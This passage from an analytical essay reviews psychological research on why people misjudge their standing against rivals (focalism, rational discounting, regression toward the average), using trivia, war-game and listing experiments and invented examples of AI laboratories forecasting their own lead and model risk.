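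The problem remains, in a milder form, when estimates of the referent vary a little. Path analyses usually report standardised weights, which state how far the comparison moves, in standard deviations, when one rating moves by one standard deviation. If everyone simply subtracts one rating from the other, the sizes of these weights have the ratio

weight of referent / weight of target = SD(referent ratings) / SD(target ratings)

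where SD is the standard deviation. People tend to agree more about the average student than about themselves, so a fair comparison will usually give the referent a smaller standardised weight. Researchers have to compare the weight they find with this ratio, and not with the weight of the target.

In a quiz experiment with 255 participants, Moore and Small corrected for how much the estimates varied. On that basis, a fair comparison would have given the other person about 80% of the weight given to the self. The actual figure was 74% when participants stated how many points above or below the other person they had scored, and 39% when they rated themselves from "well below average" to "well above average". Participants therefore still gave the other person too little weight, but the shortfall was substantial only on the less precise scale, where the wording of the answers may partly explain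 it.

The objection is strongest against the happiness result, where each person rated the same group once and the analysis compared people with each other. It is weaker against the trivia experiments. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms ran a separate analysis for each student across the 30 categories, and ratings of the opponent varied widely across categories, almost as much as ratings of the self. The opponent's knowledge still played little or no role for students who estimated their own chances, while both ratings mattered for students who estimated the opponent's chances. Limited variation in the ratings does not explain this difference, because changing the target of the question gives no obvious reason for the ratings to vary more or less. A weaker doubt remains because students thought that both players knew more about the easy categories, and a regression has trouble separating the effects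 of two ratings that rise and fall together.

Several other findings still hold because they do not rest on correlations. These include the shift in the trivia estimates when the question was about the opponent and the effect of the last picture seen. Chambers and Windschitl describe two more. Kruger gave some participants an extra mental task while they compared their abilities with other people's, and the bias grew, as expected if considering other people takes effort. In 1982 Neil Weinstein and Elizabeth Lachendro gave one group information about the risks that others face and asked another group only to think about those risks. Both groups became less optimistic about themselves by about the same amount, so people apparently already had much of the relevant information and hadn't used it.

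The effects of easy and hard contests are real, but they do not prove that people neglect one side. People may estimate the two sides differently because they know less about one of them. Differential weighting concerns only how people combine the two judgments, so, as Moore and Small point out, it cannot explain a bias already present in the separate ratings.

### A training method that every laboratory can use

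None of the experiments above involved AI developers, but an invented case shows what differential weighting would mean for AI forecasts. Suppose five equally strong laboratories each estimate a 20% chance that they will have the best model next year, as measured by an agreed test. A researcher then publishes a training method that doubles the strength of any laboratory that uses it, and all five adopt it.

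In the terms of support theory, each laboratory began with a support of 1 against a total of 4 for its rivals. It now has 2 against 8, so its chance is still 20%. But suppose that each laboratory counts all of its own gain and only half of each rival's. It then sees a support of 2 for itself and 1.5 for each of the other four:

2 / (2 + 4 × 1.5) = 25%

The five stated chances now add up to 125%. One laboratory may be right to raise its estimate, perhaps because it has more computing power to use with the new method, but they cannot all be right, because every percentage point one gains must come from the others. A shared setback, such as a chip shortage that halves everyone's strength, would have the opposite effect. If each laboratory counted only half of its rivals' losses, it would put its own chance at about 14%, and the five answers would add up to 71%.

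The effect of asking about a rival depends on why the weights are unequal. If laboratories behave like the trivia players, each will think first of its own gains from the new method and lower its estimate of a named rival's chances. An independent analyst has no laboratory of their own to favour, so focalism would matter more. When asked about any one of the five laboratories, the analyst would think mainly about what the method does for that laboratory and raise their estimate of its chances, then do the same for the next.

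## The view that a poorly known rival should count for less

An evaluator who knows one laboratory's system well and another's hardly at all has good reason to weigh them unequally. A noisier estimate predicts outcomes less well, so it should influence the prediction less. Psychologists call this rational discounting. If people discount for this reason, some of the lopsided answers in the trivia experiments may reflect a sensible use of incomplete information.

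Suppose the evaluator has tested A so thoroughly that its strength is certain, but has only a rough estimate for B. Measure both from the average of comparable systems. If the errors in the estimate are random, a standard statistical formula gives the best prediction of A's lead:

predicted lead of A = strength(A) − *r* × estimate(B)

The reliability *r* is the share of the variation in such estimates that reflects real differences between systems. Without error, *r* is 1 and the formula is plain subtraction. If half the variation is error, *r* is 0.5. When A is 2 points above average and the estimate for B is also +2, the best prediction puts A ahead by 2 − (0.5 × 2) = 1 point, because error has inflated some of the estimates of +2. When both figures are −2, the best prediction puts A 1 point behind. The arithmetic is the same as in differential weighting, with *r* in place of *w*, but here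 it is correct to give B's figure less weight.

The formula works only if the evaluator hasn't already moved the estimate of B towards the average and uses the right average. An evaluator who knows that B comes from a leading laboratory should use the average for systems from leading laboratories, because the average for all systems would make B look weaker than the evidence suggests.

Kruger and colleagues argue that discounting could also produce a gap between the two formats. They imagine a student about to face a stranger in a quiz on the history of Mesopotamia. She is sure that she knows nothing about it and has no idea what the stranger knows, so she relies on what she is sure of and expects to lose. But if someone asks her how much the stranger knows, her own ignorance is the best clue she has, and she may answer "as little as I do". She then rates herself and the stranger equally,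 even though she predicts that she will lose. Kruger and colleagues concede that the two answers are inconsistent but suggest that each could be justified. That seems generous, because if her own ignorance is a good clue to the stranger's, it is also a reason to put her chances near 50%.

### When people know one side better

The contest between a school acquaintance and a stranger tests this idea without asking participants to judge themselves. Each of the 32 students chose an acquaintance they neither strongly liked nor disliked, and the stranger was whoever sat to their right in the laboratory. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated how well they knew the acquaintance at 7.1 and the stranger at 0.2. On average, they gave the acquaintance a 62% chance of winning the easy categories and a 45% chance of winning the hard ones, though the difference between 45% and 50% could be due to chance.

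Kruger and colleagues also calculated how closely each student's predictions followed their ratings of the two contestants' knowledge. The average standardised weights were 0.88 for the acquaintance and −0.37 for the stranger, and 27 of the 32 students gave the acquaintance more weight. The students had to make the two contestants' chances add up to 100%, so checking the totals would not have revealed that the predictions depended much more on the acquaintance's rating.

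Knowledge was only part of the cause. In a follow-up, some students estimated the acquaintance's chances and others estimated the stranger's. Students gave the acquaintance less weight when the stranger was the target, although they knew no more about the stranger than the other group did. Rational discounting can't explain that, because rewording a question adds no information. It also can't explain why Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan could reverse a preference among pictures by changing when they marked the target.

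Kruger and colleagues used a war game to directly control what people knew. They told 150 students at the University of Illinois that they were generals about to fight another student's army. Each student saw ten ratings of their own army, on points such as tanks, radar and morale, and either ten ratings or only one of the enemy. The ratings shown for the two armies always had the same average, either 9 out of 10 or 2 out of 10. The table shows the average stated chance of victory.

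| Ratings of the enemy | Both armies strong | Both armies weak |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 54% |
| Ten | 52% | 57% |

Students were more confident when both armies were strong if they had only one rating of the enemy. This shared-circumstance effect disappeared with ten ratings, and the small difference in the opposite direction could have been due to chance. The standardised weight of the enemy's strength went from −0.38 to −0.60, while the weight of the strength of the student's own army hardly changed.

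The 67% may not have been a mistake. A general who has seen ten high ratings of their own army and only one high rating of the enemy's has reason to think the enemy's other ratings are lower. But by the same logic, a general with a weak army and one low rating of the enemy should expect to lose, and students in that position put their chances slightly above even. Overall optimism or some other influence must also have affected the students' answers.

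Everyday knowledge had a weaker effect. Kruger and colleagues asked 35 students at New York University how often they did 40 things compared with the typical student, on a scale from −4 to +4. The average answer for common activities was +1.23 when others can't easily observe them, such as checking the weather forecast, and +0.65 when they can, such as wearing jeans. If discounting explains this difference, answers for rare activities should also be closer to zero when the activity is public, but they averaged −0.91 for both private and public activities. The students may not have known much more about the public activities. Their confidence in their ratings of the typical student was 2.9 out of 5 for public activities and 2.5 for private ones.

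The evidence on the format gap is also split. In the acquaintance experiment, difficulty affected the direct predictions but had no reliable effect on the separate knowledge ratings, which fits discounting. In the war game, however, students who had seen only one rating of the enemy rated their own strong army 1.9 points above the enemy's strong army on a ten-point scale, a difference that discounting can't explain.

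A developer that has seen only one published score for a rival's model is in roughly the same position as the general who has only one rating of the enemy. This is an inference, because none of the experiments here tested developers.

### A model with a default standard

These experiments show that people give more weight to what they know better, but not whether they give it the right weight, because neither the war nor the contest between the acquaintance and the stranger took place. To find out, Windschitl and colleagues needed contests with real winners and a model that could express the weight as a number.

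They started from Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), in which the judged chances of two opposing sides add up to 100%. An extended version of the theory allows totals above or below 100% by adding a second comparison:

P(A beats B) = *L* × s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + (1 − *L*) × s(A) / (s(A) + *K*)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the perceived strengths of the two sides, and *K* is a default standard, such as what the judge regards as an ordinary performance. The first fraction compares A with its actual rival, and the second compares A with the default. *L*, written as lambda in the paper, is the weight on the first comparison. It ranges from 0, where the judge compares A only with the default and ignores the rival, to 1, where the judge compares A only with the rival.

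Take two equally matched AI systems, with *K* = 5 and *L* = 0.5. If both have strength 8, the chance that a judge gives to either one is

0.5 × 8/16 + 0.5 × 8/13 = 0.25 + 0.31 = 56%

and the two chances add up to 112%. If both have strength 2, it is

0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 2/7 = 0.25 + 0.14 = 39%

and they add up to 79%. The totals are wrong because the judge compares each system partly with a standard of 5, which both strong systems beat and both weak systems miss. When both systems have a strength of exactly 5, the total is 100% and the fault is invisible.

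*L* also determines how much a change in the rival affects the answer. If A stays at 8 while B improves from 8 to 12, A's chance in the real comparison falls ten points, from 50% to 40%. The judge with an *L* of 0.5 lowers their estimate by only five points, from 56% to 51%.

The default standard is much the same idea as Giladi and Klar's general standard for soaps and songs, but in a form that researchers can fit to data. It also avoids Moore and Small's objection to path analysis, because a person who compares the two sides fully has an *L* of 1 however much the estimates vary. But researchers can't tell from a low *L* whether a person thought carefully about reliability, followed the wording of the question or simply forgot the opponent.

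The formula also assumes that A's perceived strength stays the same against every rival. In *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments*, people who judged a cyclist's chances of winning a simulated race systematically violated that assumption. An evaluator would violate it too if they thought of A's programming when the rival is a programming model and of its prose when the rival is a writing assistant.

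### How much weight the rival deserved

In Windschitl and colleagues' trivia contest, 56 students at the University of Iowa answered seven questions in each of eight categories. In two more contests, also between pairs of strangers, students had 30 seconds to list as many items as they could in each of 14 categories, from tool brands (hard) to planets (easy).

Before the listing contests, the students rated how good they would be at each list and gave a reason. In one contest, 58 students wrote this down privately. In the other, 60 students said it aloud in front of their future opponent, so each had some idea of the opponent's strengths.

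After playing, the students estimated both players' scores in every category and their own chances of having won. The researchers measured insight as the correlation between a student's estimated lead over the opponent and the actual lead. They then used the score estimates as s(A) and s(B), and the student's average estimate of their own scores as *K*, and looked for two values of *L*. One made the formula best fit the student's stated chances, and the other made it best fit the student's actual wins and losses. In the table, the insight figures cover all the students, and the other rows cover the half who received no warning about neglecting the opponent.

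| | Trivia | Lists, private ratings | Lists, public ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight into one's relative advantage | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| *L* that students used | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| *L* that best predicted wins | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Students who gave the opponent too little weight | 37% | 73% | 79% |

Students gave the opponent more weight when they knew more about the opponent, as rational discounting requires, but much less weight than their knowledge justified. With private ratings, an average *L* of 0.73 would have produced the best predictions, and students used less than half of that. In the trivia contest, the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance, probably because students knew so little about a stranger's trivia knowledge that it hardly mattered how they used what they knew.

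Neglecting the opponent only slightly reduced the students' ability to tell wins from losses. Using the best *L* for each student would have raised the correlation between their stated chances and the results from 0.38 to 0.45 with private ratings, and from 0.53 to 0.58 with public ratings.

Even those gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each student's best *L* after seeing who had won. With only eight or 14 results per student, some of the fit must be luck. Windschitl and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if everyone had used the same *L*, a policy the students could have adopted in advance.

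| *L* | Trivia | Lists, private ratings | Lists, public ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the opponent) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1 (full comparison) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Each student's best *L* | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Full comparison beat the other two fixed policies in both listing contests. Ignoring the opponent came out ahead only in the trivia contest, where the difference between 0.18 and 0.10 could have been due to chance. The case for some discounting therefore depends mostly on the values fitted afterwards, which no forecaster can know before the event.

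Another weakness of those fitted values is that *L* cannot exceed 1, so any random error around a true value of 1 will pull the average below 1. Windschitl and colleagues checked for this by putting the players' real scores into the formula, which leaves no unreliable estimate to discount. The average best *L* was still only 0.79 for trivia, 0.83 for lists with private ratings and 0.86 for lists with public ratings. The best *L* for the students' own estimates was reliably lower than these figures in every contest, so the ceiling doesn't explain all of the apparent benefit. But for students who heard their opponents' ratings and received no warning, the best *L* was 0.84, almost the same as the 0.86 from real scores, so discounting had little benefit for people who knew their opponents that well.

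Windschitl and colleagues conclude that a little discounting can help people tell wins from losses, but that people usually discount too much. They found no amount of discounting that improved mean-level accuracy. According to the model, full comparison would have cut the correlation between ease and confidence in the trivia contest from 0.71 to 0.31, while the weights that best predicted wins would have left it at 0.62. A forecaster can therefore use the best weights for picking winners and still be too confident about easy contests and too pessimistic about hard ones.

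### What a warning changed

The other half of the students read the warning before judging their chances of winning. It told them that both scores mattered equally, that people mistakenly tend to think only about their own, and that they should consider both before each answer. The table shows the averages without and with the warning. In the first and last rows, lower figures are better.

| | Trivia | Lists, private ratings | Lists, public ratings |
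|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of confidence with ease | 0.71 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Correlation of confidence with wins | 0.15 → 0.06 | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.53 → 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.21 |

Mean-level accuracy improved in the first two contests. Discrimination accuracy did not improve in any of them. Its small declines were within the range expected by chance, as were the changes in the Brier score. With or without the warning, the trivia players' Brier scores were slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%.

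Windschitl and colleagues suspect that the warning made students pay more attention to the opponent indiscriminately, which removed sensible discounting along with careless neglect. The fitted weights are consistent with this. The average *L* among warned students rose to 0.59, 0.70 and 0.76 in the three contests, close to the best values for those groups. But in the contest with private ratings, only 11% of warned students individually gave the opponent the right weight, while 41% still gave too little and 48% now gave too much.

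A simpler explanation is that a student guessing a stranger's score in baroque music knows a good deal about how hard the subject is for everyone but almost nothing about how this stranger differs from other people. Giving the opponent full weight cancels out the shared difficulty, which brings the stated chances closer to 50% and improves mean-level accuracy. But to tell wins from losses, the student needs to know how the two players differ, and a warning can't provide that information. It may even make these predictions worse by giving more weight to a guess that is mostly error.

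This also limits what can be excused as rational discounting. Students had good reason to distrust their guesses about how a particular stranger differed from everyone else, but no good reason to ignore that baroque music is hard for most people. In the formula for A's lead, they should have measured from the average for baroque music, not the average for trivia in general. Likewise, a laboratory may not know how well any one rival will use a new training method, but it knows when its rivals have the method.

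Unlike the warning, learning about the opponent reduced the shared-circumstance effect. The researchers assigned students at random to the private or public version of the listing contest, so the two groups are fairly comparable. Among students who received no warning, those who heard their opponent's ratings had a lower correlation between confidence and ease (0.32 against 0.50), a higher correlation between confidence and wins (0.53 against 0.38) and a better Brier score (0.19 against 0.24). Each player only had to say how good they expected to be in each category and why. Rose, Windschitl and Smith (2012), in *Debiasing egocentrism and optimism biases in repeated competitions*, used a throwing game and found that feedback on results can also reduce the effect.

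### How far the case for discounting reaches

All of this evidence comes from students, mostly in short contests with little at stake, and each of the warned and unwarned groups had only about 30 members. The trivia contest was a separate experiment from the two listing contests, so their results may differ because of the tasks as well as what players knew about each other. Windschitl and colleagues saw no disadvantage in urging people to consider the opponent more, but they did not rule out that discounting could do more good than harm in other settings.

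Researchers also disagree about whether people adjust their weights to the quality of their information. In an unpublished 2006 experiment that Windschitl and colleagues discuss, Burson and Klayman gave some participants feedback on their own performance in a word game, on the typical performance of others, or on both. The feedback changed how much weight participants should have given to themselves and to others, but they did not adjust their weights accordingly. Windschitl and colleagues did not try to reconcile the two experiments because they differ in so many ways, including the use of percentile ranks instead of chances of winning.

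People may also arrive at roughly sensible weights without reasoning about reliability. Smith, Windschitl and Rose (2020), in *An integrated approach to biases in referent-specific judgments*, attribute the neglect of referents to quick, spontaneous comparisons, which more deliberate thought may or may not correct. On this view, people start by paying too little attention to the referent, and if this helps when the referent is poorly known, that is partly a coincidence.

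Applying the argument for discounting to AI raises a problem that the students did not face with trivia. The argument assumes that errors in the estimate of the rival are random, but a company chooses which test results to publish. If it leaves out the poor ones, outsiders will overestimate its model. Giving their estimates less weight would correct this only by accident. An evaluator would do better to lower the estimate first and then decide how much to trust it.

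Judgments of danger raise a problem even when the errors are random. Suppose five developers each know from extensive testing that their own model is much safer than the average model, and each has a rough estimate that the other four are equally safe. The formula for A's lead implies that each should discount its favorable estimates of the others and predict that its own model is the safest, although at most one of them can be right.

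## The view that estimates of a poorly known rival move toward the average

Discounting happens when an evaluator combines two estimates, but the same caution can affect an earlier step, when the evaluator is still forming an opinion of the rival. Someone who has seen little of a system will tend to guess that it is fairly ordinary, and will want good evidence before calling it excellent or terrible. This effect, called differential regression, keeps estimates of the less known system closer to the prior average (the score the evaluator expected before seeing any evidence), so the better-known system gets the more extreme score.

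A simple formula describes such an estimate:

estimate = *m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*)

Here *m* is the prior average and *x* is the score the evidence points to. The weight *w* increases with the reliability of the evidence, from 0 for worthless evidence, which leaves the estimate at *m*, to 1 for perfect evidence, which moves it to *x*.

Suppose a developer expects a typical system to score 50 on a new test. It has tested its own system thoroughly (*w* = 0.9) but knows much less about a rival's (*w* = 0.5). Both systems have the same true score, and the evidence about each one indicates that score.

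| True score of both systems | Estimate for own system | Estimate for rival | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 77 | 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 | +12 |
| 20 | 50 − 0.9 × 30 = 23 | 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 | −12 |

The developer believes it is ahead on the easy test and behind on the hard one. This is the shared-circumstance effect again, but subtracting one separate score from the other doesn't remove it, because the error is already in those scores. It could explain why students in Kruger and colleagues' war game rated their own strong army above an equally strong enemy they knew little about.

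### Right on average, wrong on easy and hard tests

The developer has good reason to estimate the rival's score at 65. Among systems for which equally thin evidence points to 80, the average true score is 65, because some of them reached 80 by luck. If half of many tests are like the first row of the table and half are like the second, the estimates for each system correctly average 50, and the apparent leads cancel out.

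The error appears only when someone who knows the results sorts the tests into easy and hard. The developer can't sort them in advance. If it had known that typical systems would score 80, it would have started from 80 and given both systems that score. The error therefore depends on how much easier or harder a test turns out to be than the developer expected.

Moore and Small used this reasoning to explain why people rate themselves above others on easy tasks and below them on hard ones. In their account, the self matters only because people usually know more about themselves than about others. For example, someone who knew every answer on a test should expect to be above average, because other people probably did well too but are unlikely to have all got everything right. Someone who knew none of the answers should expect to be below average, because others can only have done as badly or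 better.

### Trivia, photographs and two strangers

In the first of three experiments, Moore and Small gave 255 people, mostly students, a trivia quiz of ten questions. The easy version asked which country has Berlin as its capital, and the hard one asked for the capital of Azerbaijan. Before and after the quiz, participants estimated how likely they were to get each possible score, and how likely another person was. Before the quiz, they expected to score about the same as the other person. The table shows the scores they expected for both after taking it.

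| Quiz | Actual average | Estimate for self | Estimate for other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.53 | 8.26 | 8.05 |
| Hard | 1.39 | 2.62 | 3.54 |

On both quizzes, the estimates for the other person were closer to the middle of the scale. The gap of 0.21 on the easy quiz could have been due to chance (p = 0.06), so most of the evidence comes from the gap of 0.92 on the hard one. Moore and Small attribute the imbalance to participants' fairly high initial expectations, which left more room for error when the quiz was hard. Out of $4, participants bet an average of $2.63 on beating the other person after the easy quiz and $1.89 after the hard one.

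The way participants used their own results also fits the formula. With other factors held constant, each extra point a participant scored raised their estimate of their own score by 0.72 points and their estimate of the other person's by 0.36. They treated their own performance as evidence about both people, but weaker evidence about the other person.

Difficulty affected the direct and separate comparisons almost equally, as we would expect if people were comparing two regressed estimates. When Moore and Small controlled for the separate comparison, difficulty explained 4% of the variance in the direct answers, down from 15%. Most of the effect was therefore present in the separate estimates, although the remaining 4% was statistically significant.

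Half of the participants shook hands with the person in the next seat and then judged that person's score, while the other half judged the most common score among hundreds of earlier participants. Difficulty had a smaller effect on the gap between self and other for those judging their neighbour (7% of the variance against 20%). This difference is harder to explain by information alone, because a handshake reveals nothing about how much trivia someone knows. Moore and Small suggest that people may see their own result as a better guide to a similar, specific person than to an abstract one.

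People who take a trivia quiz usually have some idea of how they did, so the first experiment could not separate the effect of judging oneself from the effect of knowing more about oneself. For the second, Moore and Small chose a task that gives people little sense of how well they did. They asked 251 students to guess the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds in the easy version or within four pounds in the hard one. The researchers then told some students their own score and told others the average score of 330 earlier participants, which was 8.76 for the easy version and 1.27 for the hard one. The rest received no feedback.

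| Feedback | Hard: self / others | Gap | Easy: self / others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 / 5.44 | −0.16 | 7.33 / 6.31 | +1.02 |
| Own score | 2.94 / 3.66 | −0.72 | 8.00 / 6.85 | +1.15 |
| Others' average | 3.31 / 2.85 | +0.46 | 8.38 / 7.90 | +0.48 |

Moore and Small had predicted that students who knew more about others than about themselves would reverse the usual pattern, rating themselves below others on the easy test and above them on the hard one. The students' separate estimates reversed only on the hard test, and on the easy one they still rated themselves above others. Moore and Small attribute this to a wish to think well of oneself, which can affect estimates most when people know how others did but not how they did themselves.

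The direct comparisons changed in the same way. The researchers combined the two tests into an index that is positive when people place themselves above average on the easy test and below average on the hard one. The index was 0.40 points without feedback, 1.27 for students who knew their own score and −0.29 for those who knew the others' average. But students did not fully adopt the figures they received. Those who learned that earlier participants had averaged 1.27 on the hard test still estimated that others scored 2.85.

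In the third experiment, Moore and Small asked 113 volunteers to judge two strangers rather than themselves. Both strangers had taken the same trivia quiz, which was either easy or hard. Every volunteer read a short autobiographical paragraph by one stranger, the target, that contained nothing useful about trivia. Half of the volunteers also saw the target's completed but unmarked quiz, and the other half saw the unmarked quiz of the other stranger, the referent.

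| Quiz the volunteer saw | Target minus referent, hard quiz | Target minus referent, easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Target's | −0.25 | +0.66 |
| Referent's | +0.16 | −1.21 |

This time the pattern reversed on both quizzes. Volunteers expected the person whose answers they had seen to do better on the easy quiz and worse on the hard one. The differences on the hard quiz were small, probably because volunteers who did not know the largest moon of Saturn could not tell whether a stranger had named it correctly. Direct comparisons and bets followed the same pattern as the separate estimates.

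Moore and Small also measured how far the estimates fell short of the true scores on the easy quiz and exceeded them on the hard one. The average error was 1.28 points for the person whose quiz the volunteers had seen and 1.99 for the other. It was almost the same for the target (1.65) as for the referent (1.62), although volunteers said they had taken the target's perspective more. This is compatible with the experiments in which changing the target changed people's predictions, because information may affect how people estimate each side, while the wording of the question may affect how they combine the estimates.

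By analogy, an outside evaluator with equally good evidence about two AI systems should move both estimated scores toward the average by the same amount and see no false lead. A developer that knows a rival's released model better than its own unfinished one should make the opposite error from the developer in the first example, putting the rival ahead on a test that turns out easier than expected.

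### Ease, skill and error

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), turned this account into a formal model. They split a person's score on a quiz into two parts. *S* is the average score on the quiz, which is higher when the quiz is easy, and *L* is how far the person's skill or luck puts them above or below that average. After the quiz, the person has an impression of their own score:

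impression = *S* + *L* + *E*

*E* is the error in the impression. Before the quiz, the person expects the average to be *m* and expects *L* and *E* to be zero, but is unsure about all three. If V stands for the variance of each part, a measure of that uncertainty, and the beliefs follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the impression these weights:

- for the person's own score: *w* = (V(*S*) + V(*L*)) / (V(*S*) + V(*L*) + V(*E*))
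- for someone else's score: *w* = V(*S*) / (V(*S*) + V(*L*) + V(*E*))

The second weight is smaller because a person's own skill or luck affects only their own score. The impression is evidence about other people only to the extent that it shows how easy the quiz was. (The article prints a different weight for a person's own score. This appears to be a slip, because it conflicts with the article's statement that a person whose impression contains no error will estimate their score correctly.)

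If the variances are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, the same as the developer's. Suppose a person expected to score 50 and has the impression that they scored 80. They should attribute 15 of the 30 unexpected points to an easy quiz, 12 to their own skill or luck, and 3 to error. They therefore estimate their own score at 50 + 15 + 12 = 77 and the other person's at 50 + 15 = 65. If the quiz was in fact easy for everyone, they wrongly believe that they scored 12 points more than the other person.

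The model also predicts that people can underestimate their score while overestimating their rank. Moore and Healy tested this with 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes and earned money for accurate predictions. Participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Before the quizzes, they expected both scores to average 5.36. The last column below shows their estimated lead over the other participant minus their actual lead.

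| Quiz | Actual average | Error in own score | Error in lead over the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

After an easy quiz, participants underestimated their own score but overestimated their lead. After a hard one, they did the opposite. Across the 18 quizzes, the two errors correlated at −0.64. As the model predicts, participants who were less certain of their own score moved their estimates of it further toward the average, and those who were less certain of the other person's score made larger errors about their lead.

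In a 2007 experiment that Moore and Healy cite, Moore and Cain found a further sign that information matters. People rated themselves better than others on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, but equal to others when chance decided the result, a case in which people know no more about their own prospects than about anyone else's.

It is less clear that participants reasoned as well as they could. Each block of three quizzes contained one of each difficulty, and participants saw the full results after every quiz, including the other person's score, so they could have learned that nearly everyone did badly on the hard quizzes. Yet on those quizzes the error in their estimates of their lead was −1.46 in the first block and −1.39 in the last. Moore and Healy had expected little improvement because people who reason soundly have little to correct. But someone who had noticed the three levels of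 difficulty would have had good reason to stop moving every estimate toward a single, middling average.

Moore and Healy claim only that people's estimates usually fall between what they expected and what the evidence suggests, not that people follow Bayes' rule exactly. Even a perfect reasoner's estimates can fall outside that range. The economists Chambers and Healy prove in *Updating Toward the Signal* that estimates move toward the evidence if the distributions of prior beliefs and of errors in the evidence are both symmetric with a single peak. Someone who expects a quiz to be either very easy or very hard has beliefs with more than one peak. AI test scores may have the same shape if systems fail nearly every question until they acquire a skill and then answer nearly all of them correctly, so the simple formula could mislead an evaluator in that case.

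### Overestimating a risk while feeling safer than others

The same model applies to judgments of danger. Moore and Healy cite evidence that women greatly overestimate their chance of getting breast cancer but believe they are at less risk than other women. Americans likewise overestimate their risk of injury in a terrorist attack but think they are safer than other Americans. Both patterns would follow if people raised their estimates of a rare risk toward a higher prior average, and raised them more for others than for themselves.

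Suppose a developer believes that a typical AI model has a 10% chance of causing a certain kind of accident. Evidence correctly points to 1% for its own model and 1% for a rival's. With the same weights as before, it puts the risks at

own model: 10 + 0.9 × (1 − 10) = 1.9%

rival's model: 10 + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = 5.5%

The developer overestimates both risks but thinks the rival's model is nearly three times as dangerous as its own. An auditor who checked only the developer's figure for its own model would find that figure cautious, even though the comparison unfairly favours the developer. Asking about the rival first wouldn't correct this, because the developer would still have less evidence about the rival. This is an inference from Moore and Healy's model, which they did not test on companies.

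### What regression does not explain

Regression toward the average distorts the separate estimates, so it should affect both formats. It explains why subtracting one rating from another can still give a biased answer, but not why direct comparisons are often more biased. Moore and Healy say their theory cannot account for this difference, and their experiment used only separate estimates.

The contests run by Windschitl and colleagues show how much regression can leave unexplained. If regression were the whole explanation, the ease of a category should have correlated about equally with students' estimated lead in points and with their stated chance of winning. The table shows the correlations for students who were not warned about neglecting the opponent. The last row, from the researchers' model, shows what would have happened if students had fully compared their two score estimates.

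| Correlation of ease with | Trivia | Lists, private ratings | Lists, public ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of winning | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Estimated lead in points | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Chance of winning under full comparison | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Regression occurred in all three contests but accounted for only part of the effect. The figures do not give an exact share, because subtracting one rough estimate from another adds noise, which lowers the correlation. The model's figures, which are chances of winning like the students' answers, also suggest that regression was only part of the effect.

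Some unequal weighting remained in Moore and Small's quiz data too. Participants gave the other person's estimated score 74% of the weight of their own when they answered in points, and 39% when they answered on a verbal scale. A fair comparison would have given it about 80%, because estimates of other people varied less, which regression would also produce. Dividing by 80% removes this difference in variation. Participants then counted each point in the other person's estimated score as worth about 0.92 of a point in their own when they answered in points, and about 0.49 on the verbal scale. Regression therefore accounts for nearly all of the bias in the point comparisons but leaves much of the bias on the verbal scale unexplained.

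How much differential regression explains also depends on whom people focus on. Moore and Small describe an earlier experiment by Moore and Kim in which it accounted for 66% of the effect of difficulty on bets when people focused on themselves, but only 16% when they focused on an opponent they knew little about.

### Discounting the same rival twice

Regression and discounting are two ways to allow for the same uncertainty, and an evaluator who does both will allow for it twice. Call the evidence about the two systems *x*(A) and *x*(B), and its weights *w*(A) and *w*(B). The best prediction of A's lead is

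lead = *w*(A) × (*x*(A) − *m*) − *w*(B) × (*x*(B) − *m*)

An evaluator working from the raw evidence should therefore give the two systems unequal weights. But each term is simply the regressed estimate of that system minus *m*. When we subtract one from the other, *m* cancels out:

lead = estimate(A) − estimate(B)

Once the evaluator has properly regressed both estimates toward the average, they should give them equal weight when comparing them. If they discount B again by the same factor, the weight on the evidence about B becomes *w*(B) squared.

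In the first example, the evidence put both systems at 80, and proper regression gave 77 for the better-known system and 65 for the rival, so the best prediction was a lead of 12 points. An evaluator who then halves the rival's 15 points above average because the evidence is thin puts the rival at 57.5 and predicts a lead of 19.5 points. When the evidence puts both systems at 20, the same mistake turns a predicted deficit of 12 points into one of 19.5.

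In practice, people may regress their estimates only part of the way. Suppose the evaluator lowers the rival from 80 to 74 when the evidence justifies 65. Some discounting is still appropriate. If *s* is the share of the distance from the average that the evaluator has kept, the right weight for the remaining step is

remaining weight = *w*(B) / *s*

Here *s* is 24/30, or 0.8, so the remaining weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the 24 points still above average by this weight gives 15, so the rival's estimate becomes 65, which is correct. If the original estimate had not regressed at all, *s* would be 1 and the full discount would apply. If it had already regressed by the right amount, *s* would equal *w*(B), so the remaining weight would be 1 and no further discount would apply.

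The students in Windschitl and colleagues' contests seem to have been in this intermediate position. In a footnote, the researchers report some evidence that students regressed their estimates of the opponent's scores more than their estimates of their own, but not enough to rule out a benefit from further discounting. This helps explain why the weights that best predicted wins gave the opponent less than full weight. In the listing contests, though, students gave the opponent much less weight than that, so many of them probably overcorrected.

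One reason people might not move their estimates far enough toward the average is overconfidence in the precision of their knowledge. In Moore and Healy's experiment, the score ranges that participants were about 90% sure of contained the true score only 73% of the time.

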